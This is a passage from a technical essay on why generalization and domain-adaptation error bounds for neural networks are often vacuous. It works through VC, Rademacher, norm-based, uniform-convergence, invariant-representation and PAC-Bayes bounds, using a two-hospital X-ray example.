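The bound is loose even when we know every probability exactly, because it uses the worst pair of classifiers. Estimating the source error and the divergence from finite samples adds one more term for each. For a deep network, either term alone usually exceeds 1.

### The VC term for a small network

The term for the source error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{m}\Big(d\log\tfrac{2em}{d}+\log\tfrac4\delta\Big)}$$

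where d is the VC dimension of H, m is the number of labeled source examples and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Breitholtz and Johansson ran some of their tests on LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits that has about 60,000 weights. Suppose for now that its VC dimension equals its number of weights, and take m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Then 2em/d is 4.53, and its natural logarithm is 1.51. Multiplying by d gives about 90,650, to which log(4/δ) adds only 4.4. Four fiftieth-thousandths of the sum is 7.25, and the square root of that is 2.69. A network that makes no mistakes on its 50,000 training images therefore gets an upper limit of 269% on its source error, before any shift comes in.

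More data lowers this term slowly. It reaches 1 at about 1.1 million labeled images and 0.1 at about 240 million.

The large number comes from d log(2em/d), which is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways H can label 2m inputs (the training sample and an imaginary second sample of the same size). A class with few possible labelings is unlikely to fit a sample by luck. With two labels, 100,000 images have only 2^100,000 possible labelings. The logarithm of that number is about 69,300, well below the formula's value of 90,650 for LeNet-5, so the formula allows for more labelings than exist at this sample size. Using the true maximum instead lowers the term to 2.35, where it stays as long as H can label all 2m inputs in every possible way.

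Setting d equal to the number of weights also makes the bound look tighter than it is. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. The lower limit also holds for units built from higher-degree polynomial pieces, so in both cases the VC dimension can grow faster than the number of weights.

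Their proof encodes many labels in the binary digits of single weights and uses later layers to extract those digits. With 60,000 weights in eight layers, the construction reaches a VC dimension of at least 447,000, more than seven times the number of weights. At that value, reducing the source term to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion labeled images. The VC dimension depends on every possible setting of the weights, including settings like these that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

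### Random labels

Rademacher complexity, unlike the VC dimension, depends on which images the sample contains. To compute it, we label each training image +1 or −1 by a coin flip, find the classifier in H that agrees with the most labels, and subtract its rate of disagreement from its rate of agreement. The complexity is the average of this difference over many rounds of coin flips. It is near 0 when the best classifier typically matches barely more than half the labels, and 1 when H can fit any labeling of the sample. With high probability, the true error is at most the training error plus this complexity and a small term that doesn't depend on H.

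Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran essentially this test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They trained ordinary networks on standard image collections with the labels replaced by random ones. The networks could fit the random labels perfectly by memorizing them, so the Rademacher complexity of such a class is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous again, even though the same networks classify new images well after training on the real labels.

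Other penalties that ignore the labels can't do much better. If the labels are coin flips, every classifier has a true error of 0.5, but a network that has memorized the training labels has a training error of 0, so a valid penalty must be at least 0.5. Switching to real labels doesn't change the hypothesis class, the images or the sample size, so the penalty is still at least 0.5, and the bound can't show that the network does better than chance.

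Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that the experiment concerns only a class fixed in advance, which contains either everything the network can compute or everything training could reach on some data, however improbable. A penalty that depends on the trained network could still be small for real labels and large for random ones.

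### Norm-based bounds that grow with the data

Many researchers therefore replaced the number of weights with measures of their size. One common measure is the spectral norm of a layer, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Another is the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values. The resulting bounds multiply such quantities, then divide by the square root of m and by the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next best score.

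Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two of these bounds, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one by Neyshabur and colleagues, change with the amount of training data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units to classify MNIST handwritten digits, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

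The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to m, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Both bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error drops to about 30% of its former value while the bounds become more than six times larger. The VC term is enormous, but it does shrink with more data.

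Measuring distance from a better reference point than the starting weights would not have helped. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on independent samples, and the two networks in a pair also ended up farther apart as m grew. The trend does depend on the training method, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches of images per training step. I still count the small-batch result heavily against the bounds, because test error fell there as usual.

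A later paper, *Position* (2025), describes many generalization measures for deep learning as fragile.

### Keeping only what training produces

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem. To test this, they restricted the class to the classifiers that the training algorithm would output for the given distribution, and asked how small a uniform convergence bound could then be.

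Their main example is a linear classifier with far more weights than training examples. The labels are +1 and −1, and each input has two parts. The first part carries the label: it is 2u for inputs labeled +1 and −2u for inputs labeled −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part is noise, made up of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. After m examples the weights on the two parts are

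$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

where y_i is the label of the i-th example and x₂ its noise. The first set of weights points in exactly the right direction, and the second is a sum of all the noise in the training data.

The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum of an input's coordinates. If we multiply that sum by the true label, a positive result means a correct answer:

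| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | near 0 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise in a new input is independent of the noise stored in the weights, so its contribution mostly cancels out. If D is 1,000 times m, this contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier misclassifies only about 0.004% of new inputs. But reversing the noise in every training input produces a sample that the classifier gets entirely wrong.

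This reversed sample rules out a useful two-sided bound. Let S be a training sample, S′ its reversed version and h_S the classifier trained on S. Gaussian noise is as likely as its negative, so S′ is as likely to arise as S. A two-sided uniform convergence bound at δ = 0.05 may exclude 5% of samples. On each remaining sample, the sample error of every classifier in the class must differ from its true error by no more than the bound. We restrict the class to the classifiers h_S for the remaining samples S.

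The chance that S or S′ is among the samples set aside is at most 10%. We can therefore choose an S for which both remain and h_S behaves as in the table, as it does for nearly every S. Then h_S belongs to the class and S′ is one of the samples that the bound must cover. h_S has 100% error on S′ but a true error of about 0.004%, so the bound must be at least 99.99%. Setting samples aside doesn't avoid this, because each classifier has its own bad sample and the same 5% must be set aside for all classifiers.

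Every classifier in the shrunken class has a tiny true error, so a better choice of class can't fix the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter show that letting the bound vary by classifier doesn't help either. The example also reproduces the growing norms. The weight vector has a length of about 6√m, so a norm-based bound that divides by √m levels off at a constant instead of falling.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a trained network. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions and lay on two spheres with the same center, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart, using training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network got all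 of these points wrong, although the new sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. Near each training point, the learned boundary bulged far enough to put both spheres on the same side, while elsewhere it mostly ran between them.

The theorem proves that uniform convergence can fail in this way, and the spheres example shows that ordinary training can lead to this failure. The paper conjectures that deep networks in general have simple boundaries with many tiny irregularities around the training data. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

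### Does the failure run in the harmful direction?

A guarantee has to rule out a true error much higher than the sample error. In both examples, a good classifier does badly on an unlucky sample, so its sample error is higher than its true error. Bartlett and Long object that the examples don't affect guarantees of good accuracy, which require only that bad classifiers rarely do well on the sample.

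Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided and hard to make one-sided. They extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of a randomly drawn classifier and usually appear in one-sided form. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that a one-sided version of their result is impossible, because if every classifier in the shrunken class has a true error of at most 0.004%, none can have a true error more than 0.004 percentage points above its sample error. But this doesn't give a user a bound, since selecting that class requires already knowing the true errors. The 2026 paper adds that other negative results do cover one-sided uniform convergence, and it proves, under a condition, one that had been a conjecture.

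Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided tool and apply it to a different classifier. Their surrogate Q is a classifier, possibly a random one, that resembles the trained classifier h but retains less information about the training sample. Writing L_D for true error and L_S for error on the training sample, they split the average gap into three parts:

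$$\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_S(h)]=\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_D(Q)]+\mathbb E[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)]+\mathbb E[L_S(Q)-L_S(h)]$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part, and other arguments deal with the differences between h and Q.

In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 40 bits and 1,000 training strings, it errs on at most 1,000 of about a trillion possible strings. But a sample made of those flipped strings is as likely to be drawn as the training sample, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before.

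The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits. On average this leaves the true error unchanged, and the training error barely rises. But the expected error on the sample of opposites falls from 100% to about 2^(−k), because the surrogate errs there only when the random bits match the ones they replaced. With k = 20, the theorem limits the average gap between true and training error to about 0.7%.

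That answers the claim that uniform convergence has no role to play in such cases. It doesn't give a recipe for an actual deep network, because Negrea and colleagues design the surrogate with full knowledge of the distribution and the algorithm. Their other example, in linear regression, uses a surrogate trained on labels with the noise removed, and nobody outside the theory has those labels. (A later correction to the paper narrowed the conditions for this second result.)

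Bartlett and Long study linear regression with more features than examples, where the learner fits noisy training values exactly and chooses the smallest weights that do so. Under suitable conditions, this learner predicts new data nearly as well as possible. Bartlett and Long ask whether any bound based only on the learned model, the number of examples and δ could guarantee this, and they reach a negative result.

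The proof compares two situations that produce the same distribution of learned models. In the first, there are only 2n different inputs, and the learner draws about 1.39n examples, which cover about n of them. It has seen around 35% of all inputs exactly once, and on these its prediction repeats one noisy value, so it predicts poorly. In the second, the learner draws n examples from a continuous distribution, never sees the same input twice, and predicts well. A repeated input affects the learned model only through the average of its values, and Bartlett and Long choose the noise in the second situation to match those averages. A bound that uses only the model and the sample size can't distinguish the two situations, so because it must be large in the first, it is also large in the second.

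The formal result assumes that the bound is valid for a broad set of well-behaved distributions and that a modest increase in sample size never worsens it by more than a constant factor. Under these assumptions, for some harmless-looking distributions, the learner's excess error over the best possible predictor shrinks like 1/√n, while for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2. This holds however the bound is derived, even without uniform convergence.

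The theorem concerns squared error in linear regression, so it leaves the question open for deep classifiers. It also doesn't cover bounds that use the training data, which could take into account repeated inputs, and these occur only in the first situation. I think this is a reason to look for bounds that use data as well as weights. The simplest of these uses data held out from training.

### The same problem under shift

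All these results concern a single distribution. In the bound for the second hospital, the source-error term is easy to fix. Suppose the first hospital keeps 10,000 labeled X-rays out of training. The network is fixed before anyone evaluates it on them, so no penalty for the richness of H is necessary. With probability at least 95%, the true source error exceeds the error on those X-rays by at most 0.012.

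The divergence has no such remedy, because it is a maximum over the whole class. The second square-root term of the bound accounts for the error in estimating it from m′ unlabeled inputs per distribution, and must cover every disagreement region at once. The term contains 2d instead of d because Ben-David and colleagues bound the VC dimension of the disagreement regions by twice that of H. With d = 60,000 and m′ = 50,000, the term is about 21, almost eight times the source term. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 4.4 billion unlabeled images from each hospital.

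Most of this penalty is unnecessary. The region where the true difference between source and target is largest doesn't depend on the samples, so the difference measured on it is close to the true one. The maximum measured difference over all regions is at least as high as the one on this region. At the same sample sizes, half the true divergence is therefore at most 0.008 above half the exact sample divergence, with probability 95%.

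For a deep network, the sample divergence is far too large. Suppose both samples come from the same hospital, so that the true divergence is 0. Telling the samples apart is then a random-label task. If some setting of the weights can fit random labels on the pooled images, it separates the samples perfectly, so half the estimated divergence is 1 and the error bound is vacuous. Testing the domain classifier on fresh images reveals the memorization, but it gives only a lower bound on the divergence, and the error bound needs an upper bound.

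Restricting the class to classifiers that training produces doesn't solve this either, as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows. Suppose two unlabeled samples of m inputs each come from the distribution in their example. The restricted class very probably contains a classifier that was trained on a copy of the first sample with the noise reversed, and that gets every input in the first sample wrong. A classifier trained on unrelated data gets nearly all of those inputs right, and both classifiers get nearly all of the second sample right. The two classifiers therefore disagree on almost all of the first sample and almost none of the second. Half the estimated divergence is then close to 1, even though both samples come from the same distribution and both classifiers are nearly perfect on it.

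Bartlett and Long's objection does not apply to the divergence. A good classifier that does badly on an unlucky sample does not prevent a one-sided bound on source error, but in the divergence the same bad luck counts as evidence of shift and raises the bound on target error.

Some bounds multiply the sample-size penalty by a measure of shift instead of adding the two, so a penalty of 0.05, which is small when the source and target are alike, becomes 0.5 when the shift factor is 10. Breitholtz and Johansson attribute much of the looseness they observed to sample-size terms, especially where these interact with the shift. They obtained much smaller values by combining PAC-Bayes bounds with a prior learned from part of the data.

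## What can unlabeled target data not reveal?

More unlabeled X-rays reduce the sampling error in the divergence estimate, but no number of them reveals the joint error λ, because it depends on target labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose X-ray brightness at the first hospital is uniformly distributed over [0, 1], and an X-ray there is diseased when its brightness exceeds 0.31. The second hospital's scanner produces brightness values uniformly distributed over [1, 2]. In one possible world, all of the second hospital's patients are diseased, and in another, all are healthy. The source labels, source inputs and target inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so everything computed from them does too, including the trained classifier, the divergence and any bound on the error.

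If H contains only thresholds, λ is 0 in the all-diseased world, because the threshold 0.31 makes no errors on the source or target. In the all-healthy world, the best threshold labels every X-ray healthy and misclassifies 69% of the source, so λ is 0.69. No estimator could distinguish these two values, however much unlabeled target data it used.

Choosing the classifier more cleverly doesn't help, because any classifier's label for a target X-ray is correct in exactly one of the two worlds. Its target errors in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. If the learner makes random choices, the same holds for its average errors.

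The problem is even worse for an error bound. The learned threshold labels every target X-ray diseased, so its target error is 1 in the all-healthy world. An upper bound that holds there with 95% probability must be 1 or higher in at least 95% of samples. The unlabeled data have the same distribution in the all-diseased world, so the bound must be vacuous just as often there, even though the classifier makes no target errors.

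Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, meaning the input distribution changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The hospitals share no brightness values, so in either world a single rule can label both hospitals' data correctly.

### The impossibility theorems

The divergence in this example is at its maximum. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift does not suffice even when combined with either a small divergence or a small λ. By their definition, assumptions suffice if some learner can get as close as we like to the best target error in H, with any chosen probability below 1, using sample sizes that depend only on that closeness and probability.

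We can reuse the interval divided into 100 cells, with source inputs in the odd-numbered cells and target inputs in the even-numbered ones, because its divergence is small (half the HΔH-divergence for thresholds was 0.02). Suppose every source X-ray is healthy. If the target X-rays are all healthy too, λ is 0, and if they are all diseased, λ is 0.98. The labeled source data and unlabeled target data are the same in both cases. The theorem extends this construction to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which includes every class of finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs.

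A small λ requires a different example. Suppose brightness at the first hospital again varies evenly over [0, 1], but X-rays are diseased above 0.15, healthy between 0.05 and 0.15, and diseased again below 0.05. The second hospital's X-rays all lie below 0.05, at values that fall between the source values, so the hospitals share none. If the second hospital's patients are all diseased, a threshold of 0 errs on 10% of the source and none of the target, so λ is 0.10. If they are all healthy, a threshold of 0.15 errs on 5% of the source and none of the target, so λ is 0.05. Knowing that λ is at most 0.10 therefore doesn't determine any target label. This theorem requires that, on some part of the input space, there are more than two regions that classifiers in H label 1, and that these regions are nested inside one another, as they are for thresholds and linear classifiers.

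Both theorems fix the input distributions first. Then, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labeling makes the target error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The labeling may depend on the learner, so the theorems rule out a guarantee but do not imply that a particular network will fail at a particular hospital.

The last example also shows the danger of reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.15, because 5% is less than 10%, and so labels every target X-ray healthy. Reweighting concentrates on the source X-rays below 0.05, which are diseased, and therefore labels every target X-ray diseased. This lowers the target error from 1 to 0 if the patients are diseased, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are healthy. Ben-David and colleagues use a pair of examples like this to argue that we can't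 determine from unlabeled data when reweighting is safe.

By the original bound, a small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing. The other combinations are still not enough under overlap, where every possible target input can also occur in the source, because the source could make those inputs so rare that a finite sample would almost certainly contain none of them.

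Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even if some classifier in a small class is perfect on the target. In some settings, however, most of that sample can be unlabeled target data, and the number of source labels needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. Unlabeled data can therefore be very useful when an assumption connects them to the labels.

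### Prediction sets have the same problem

A classifier could also express its uncertainty by returning a set of labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for each true class, the set contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Always returning both "healthy" and "diseased" meets this requirement without any target labels, but is as uninformative as a vacuous bound.

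Suppose 20% of the second hospital's X-rays are unusually dark, and another 20% are ordinary X-rays of diseased patients. The dark ones might all be healthy or all be diseased. If they are diseased, they make up half of the diseased class, so a rule that covers 90% of that class must include "diseased" for at least 80% of the dark X-rays. The two cases are indistinguishable without target labels, so the rule must do the same when the dark X-rays are healthy. At least 16% of the hospital's X-rays then carry an unnecessary label.

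Han and colleagues prove a general version for a fixed score that measures how poorly a label fits an input. It applies when, for some class, every input in one region scores clearly worse than the cutoff that would suffice for another region. Two target distributions then match all the unlabeled data but need different cutoffs, so any rule that is valid for both returns unnecessarily large prediction sets on one of them. The result holds even with unlimited source labels and unlimited unlabeled target inputs, but not if we assume covariate shift or a limit on how far the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change.

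The proposed remedy is to label some target data. For 90% coverage of both classes with 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 42 labeled X-rays from each class to give a finite cutoff. For K classes and cutoffs accurate to within τ, the total number of labels grows in proportion to K log K/τ² at fixed confidence, provided scores are not too sparse near the correct cutoffs.

### Training features to hide the hospital

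Many adaptation methods try to shrink the terms of the bound other than λ. The best known is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. An encoder turns each X-ray into a list of features, from which a label classifier predicts disease and a domain classifier predicts which hospital the X-ray came from. The domain classifier learns to identify the hospital, while the encoder learns features that help the label classifier but make the hospital harder to predict. If the domain classifier ends up doing no better than chance, the estimated H-divergence between the hospitals' features is 0.

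The bound still holds for an encoder g and a label classifier h if we replace the input distributions with the feature distributions S_g and T_g, and λ with λ_g, the lowest joint error any classifier can achieve on those features. DANN trains g and h to lower the source error and the divergence between S_g and T_g, but λ_g changes with g, and nothing in the training keeps it small.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the lowest combined source and target error that a single classifier can achieve rises from 0 to 1 when a representation aligns the two domains. The source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and are labeled 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and are labeled 1 below 3/2. Before alignment, a classifier that labels only the inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 as 1 is perfect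 on both.

Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both feature distributions are then uniform on [0, 1], so the divergence is 0 for any class of classifiers. But source features have the label 1 above 1/2, and target features have the label 1 below 1/2. Whatever label a classifier gives to a feature value, it is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so

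$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)=1\quad\text{for every }h$$

A classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong. The bound holds, because it gives 0 + 0 + 1, but the two terms that the learner can measure are both 0. (A critic that sees only these features can't disagree with the classifier on the target without also disagreeing on the source, so it would miss the failure too.)

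An encoder that keeps the shift for the source but sends each target input x to 2 − x would have worked perfectly. Both feature distributions are again uniform on [0, 1], and now both have the label 1 above 1/2. The source error and the divergence are 0 with either encoder, so a learner without target labels cannot use those terms to choose the right one.

### When label proportions differ

Perfectly matching the feature distributions also causes errors whenever the class proportions differ between source and target. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source is 50% dogs and 50% cats, and the target is 25% dogs and 75% cats. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier predicts "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore labels half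 of the target animals as dogs, so it misclassifies at least 25% of the target animals.

Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no values. Write Y_S and Y_T for the distributions of the true labels. Applying a classifier to the features can't increase the distance between source and target, and on each domain the distance between the true and predicted label proportions is at most the square root of the error. The triangle inequality then gives

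$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le d_{JS}(S_g,T_g)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)}$$

and hence, when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions,

$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(S_g,T_g)\big)^2$$

In the cats and dogs example, the label distributions are about 0.22 apart, so with perfectly matched features the general formula gives a minimum of 0.024 for the sum of the two errors. Counting predictions gives a minimum of 0.25, so the formula is far from tight. In the example with inputs on the line, both domains have equal label proportions and the formula gives 0, although the errors sum to 1. Equal label proportions therefore remove one cause of failure but don't ensure that the encoder matches the right classes.

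Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers between three digit-image datasets with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source training accuracy kept improving. Their theory predicts such a decline, but these runs don't separate the effect of differing label proportions from the effect of matching source images to target images of the wrong digit.

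### Discarding less, or matching less

The encoder in the example on the line also shows that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for the features. A single rule labels the inputs in both domains, but the encoder maps a source input and a target input with opposite labels to the same feature value, so the features can't distinguish them.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson et al., 2019) assumes covariate shift for the inputs. As Zhao and colleagues report, its upper bound on target error includes the information that an encoder loses when we can't recover the input from the features. An invertible encoder loses no information, but it also leaves the total variation distance between source and target unchanged. If the hospitals share no inputs, a sufficiently flexible domain classifier can therefore still tell them apart perfectly.

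Wu and colleagues instead relax the matching, requiring only that the target density in feature space is at most 1 + β times the source density. In the cats and dogs example, β = 0.5 is enough to allow a perfect classifier, because cats are 1.5 times as common in the target. The requirement sets no lower limit on the target density, so some source features can be rare or absent in the target.

This still doesn't stop the encoder from matching cats with dogs. Wu and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the inputs and prove that

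$$\varepsilon_T\le(1+\beta)\,\varepsilon_S+3\delta_1+2(1+\beta)\,\delta_2+\delta_3$$

Here δ₁ is the share of target inputs whose features violate the density limit. After we set aside a share δ₂ of the source, the features of the two source classes must be at least a distance Δ apart. The assumption requires that, for all but a share δ₃ of target inputs, a chain of target inputs leads to one that has the same label and that the source also covers. Each step in the chain must be shorter than Δ/L, where L is the largest factor by which the encoder stretches distances. Such a step moves the features by less than Δ, so the chain can't jump from one class to the other.

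With a source error of 0.02, β = 0.5, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.01 and δ₃ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. Wu and colleagues illustrate the chain condition with a source of small and medium cats and dogs and a target of medium and large ones, where the medium animals connect the two. In the example on the line, an empty gap separates source from target, so no chain exists, δ₃ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The hospital can estimate the other terms from the data it has, but it needs target labels to check that the chains preserve the label.

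### Bounds that include a change in the label rule

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an upper bound that replaces λ with a direct comparison of the two label rules, f_S and f_T:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_{\tilde H}(S,T)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}$$

where d_H̃ is a divergence over regions on which two classifiers differ by more than some amount. The last term measures concept shift, a change in the probability of a label given the input. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this term is not well defined when source and target have different inputs. At an X-ray that only the second hospital can produce, the source distribution doesn't determine f_S, so we could give it any value.

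Their solution is to compare the labels of different but nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the source distribution onto the target when moving probability costs more over longer distances. A small penalty makes the resulting pairing of source and target inputs unique. The final form, in Chen and Xia (2026), *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, is

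$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+L_hL'_\ell\,S_{\mathrm{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$$

S_cov is the transport cost, and S_cpt is the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. L_h limits how fast the classifier's output changes with its input, while L_ℓ and L′_ℓ limit how fast the loss changes with the true label and the classifier's output, respectively. The errors are average losses on outputs such as probabilities, because a classifier that outputs hard labels jumps at its decision boundary and so has no finite L_h.

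Chen and Xia need labeled samples from both the source and the target to estimate S_cpt. In the two worlds with brightness on [0, 1] and [1, 2], S_cov is 1 in both, while S_cpt is 0.31 if all target patients are diseased and 0.69 if they are all healthy. Without target labels, the hospital can't tell which value is right, so it must assume an upper limit on S_cpt, much as it would have had to assume one on λ.

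A hospital with target labels can instead measure its error directly, as with the held-out source X-rays. With 1,000 labeled target X-rays, the upper limit at 95% confidence is only 0.039 above the measured error, and calculating it requires no Lipschitz constants such as L_h. The bound is more useful for explaining the error, because it separates the contribution of changed inputs from that of changed labels.

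Chen and Xia tested the bound on enzyme stability data, using 60 enzyme families as the source and the other 120 as separate targets. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the test errors, and the concept term was large. The bound also followed the test error well on a benchmark of colored digits. On PACS, a set of object images in different styles, it was looser but showed the same trend.

However, these estimates are weaker than a guarantee. The published convergence result for S_cov sets the transport penalty to zero, while the one for S_cpt requires a positive penalty, so the two results don't cover the same setting. If labels are noisy, the estimate of S_cpt may also converge to too high a value.

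### Which assumption links the label rules?

A useful bound without target labels has to exclude some target labelings in advance. The common assumptions do this in different ways:

| Assumption | Resulting limit on target error | What label-free target data can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with target density at most W times source density | W times the source error | Whether the label rule stayed the same |
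| Small λ | Source error plus half the HΔH-divergence plus the assumed λ | Whether any classifier in H suits both domains |
| The true rule belongs to a simple class | The largest target disagreement between the trained classifier and any rule in the class that fits the source | Whether the true rule belongs to the class |

Covariate shift with overlap doesn't require the label rule to be simple, but the bound on target error weakens when the density ratio is large. Suppose a certain kind of X-ray makes up 1% of the source and 10% of the target. A network that is wrong on exactly those X-rays has a source error of 1% and a target error of 10%. If some target inputs can't occur in the source, no finite W bounds the density ratio, and their whole share of the target must be added to the bound on target error.

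The target labelings that a small λ rules out depend on H. For thresholds, λ = 0 rules out the all-healthy world. But a network that can recognize the hospital can label the source correctly and then call every target X-ray healthy or every one diseased, so λ can be 0 in both worlds. For a class of such networks, we learn very little about the target labels from a small λ, and the divergence is also at its maximum.

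Assuming a simple rule can settle the target labels even when the hospitals share no inputs, as with the threshold at 0.31. But allowing slightly more complex rules can leave those labels unsettled. If the rule may instead be an interval, "diseased between a and b", the source labels still fix a at 0.31, but b could be anywhere from 1 to 2 or beyond. It is then possible again that all the target patients are healthy, or that all are diseased.

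## How loose are the bounds when they are computed for real networks?

If covariate shift and overlap both hold, a hospital can estimate its target error from source labels, however complicated the label rule is. Breitholtz and Johansson built two image tasks to satisfy both conditions and computed complete bounds for networks trained on them. A bound that is vacuous even under these favorable conditions is unlikely to be informative in a real hospital.

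### From 25 published bounds to four

None of the papers behind the 25 bounds in Breitholtz and Johansson's table gives a value for its full bound. Some give values for one or two terms, generally for models simpler than neural networks.

Sixteen of the bounds are intractable for networks, and 22 contain a term that requires target labels, usually λ or a variant of it. If the source and target distributions overlap, reweighted source data could in principle give an estimate of λ, but this requires finding the best joint classifier first. Breitholtz and Johansson add that bounding λ from above is as hard as the original problem.

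Under covariate shift and overlap, only three bounds require no data beyond what is available. One measures shift as the largest difference between source and target averages over a chosen family of functions, and two use the importance weight, the ratio of target density to source density at an input. Of the three, only the bound that Germain and colleagues published in 2016 had a sample-size term that can be computed for a network, because it came from PAC-Bayes theory. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rewrote the other two in PAC-Bayes form. For completeness, they also included a 2013 bound by Germain and colleagues, using target labels to compute the term that requires them.

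### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random classifier, which draws its weights from some distribution each time it makes a prediction. We choose one distribution, the prior π, without looking at the data on which we evaluate the bound. The posterior ρ may depend on all the data, and normally it is centered on the trained weights. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ρ is from π, and is 0 when they are equal. Breitholtz and Johansson use a version by David McAllester, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a sample of m examples:

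$$\varepsilon(\rho)\le\frac1\gamma\,\hat\varepsilon(\rho)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}$$

Here ε(ρ) is the average true error of classifiers drawn from ρ, ε̂(ρ) is their average error on the sample, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that we fix in advance. The inequality holds for every posterior at once. It has no term for the richness of H, so the penalty is small even for a huge network if training leaves it close to the prior.

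Suppose both distributions are Gaussian and give every weight the same standard deviation σ. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.03 and training moves each of LeNet-5's 60,000 weights by 0.03, the KL divergence is 30,000. With 50,000 images, γ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term (the second term of the bound) is 1.2. This is lower than the 2.69 from the VC calculation for the same network, but the bound is still vacuous.

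A σ of 0.3 would reduce the term to 0.012, but with noise of that size added to each weight, the random classifier's predictions would probably be very inaccurate.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

The weights of a network move far from their random starting values within a few epochs, or passes through the data. A prior centered on those starting values therefore gives a large KL divergence. The solution is to center the prior closer to where training will end. Breitholtz and Johansson follow a method by Dziugaite and colleagues:

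1. Split the labeled source sample at random and set aside a share α of it for the prior. Many of the runs use 30%.
2. Train the network on that share for one epoch. The resulting weights are the center of the prior.
3. Continue training from those weights on the whole source sample, for five epochs. The final weights are the center of the posterior.
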